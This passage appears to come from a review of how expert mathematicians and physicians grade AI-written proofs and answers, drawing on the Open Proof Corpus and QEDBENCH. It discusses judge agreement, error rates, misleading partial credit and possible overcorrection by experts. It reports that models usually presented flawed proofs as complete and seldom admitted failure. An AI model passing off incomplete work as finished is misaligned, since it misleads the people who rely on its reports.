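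Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges for *The Open Proof Corpus*, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They judged 43% of 5,062 model-written proofs of competition problems to be correct. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, so the judges usually had to find the flaw in a proof presented as complete.

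Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80, twice that of the dermatologists who scored GPT-4V's explanations. If p is the chance that one judge is wrong, and the two judges err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The formula assumes that judges are equally likely to reject a sound proof and to pass a flawed one, but Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked. If every mistake was an overlooked error, each judge passed about 8% of the flawed proofs. The true figure could be higher, because two judges who miss the same error agree with each other.

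The judges' results are hard to compare with those of the high-school graduates who accepted about half of the wrong answers they saw with a full reasoning trace. The two groups saw different problems, and the judges had official solutions for many of theirs. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also had a list of possible gaps from another model. Some of their success may come from this help rather than their expertise.

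*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used a finer scale for university-level proofs. Its 48 graders, who had at least taken doctoral courses in mathematics or theoretical computer science, graded more than 1,300 proofs in their own fields as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The main results use the settled scores, so they do not show how often the first two graders agreed.

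Many proofs in analysis, the theory behind calculus, scored 0.75. They had a sound structure but a subtle, fatal gap, such as confusing pointwise with uniform convergence. In pointwise convergence, a sequence of functions approaches its limit at every point, but it may do so much more slowly at some points than at others. Uniform convergence rules this out, and some theorems fail without it. A proof that confuses the two can look right to anyone who doesn't check which kind each theorem needs.

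The graders marked the errors in the incomplete proofs and gave credit for the rest, as a teacher would, so partial credit doesn't mean that they mistook these proofs for complete ones. But it makes average scores a poor measure of how often specialists accept a proof. If six proofs out of ten score 1 and four score 0.75, the average is 0.9, although specialists found a fatal gap in four of them. Physicians could likewise give a high average rating to answers despite noticing errors that they would not have accepted in practice.

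The graders were stricter than their instructions in some cases. Gonzalez and colleagues had told them to give full marks to any logically complete proof, even if it took an unusual route. Yet the graders often took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a model assumed without justification that a graph was finite, or used an advanced theorem in place of the central argument. The unjustified assumption is a real error, but using the theorem may not be, because a proof that cites it correctly may be complete.

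If some of those proofs were complete, the deductions look like overcorrection. But the graders might have been as strict with a student who took the same shortcut, and we can't tell without human-written proofs to compare. They were lenient in complex analysis, where they let proofs leave out routine steps, while several AI graders marked the same proofs down.

### Telling a fair penalty from overcorrection

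The label experiments offer more support for the idea that expertise changes which cues persuade people than for overcorrection. A professional's name raised lay readers' trust, while knowing that an AI was the author lowered the scores physicians gave and hardly affected the public's. This contrast depends on three physicians and an old model, so it needs to be replicated. The ratings also don't show that physicians rejected the answers, since a physician who calls a sound answer debatable might still act on it.

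A better experiment would give specialists and lay readers the same answers with randomly assigned source labels. First, separate experts who didn't know the source and could consult references would decide which answers were sound. If the AI label lowered specialists' scores only for flawed answers, it would have made the specialists more careful. Lower scores for sound answers would point to overcorrection, especially if the specialists also declined to use those answers.

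The experiment would also need to use current models. GPT-3 made frequent mistakes, so it was reasonable to doubt a debatable answer because GPT-3 wrote it. The same level of doubt could be too high for a more accurate model, and physicians who based their opinion of AI on older systems may not have updated it.
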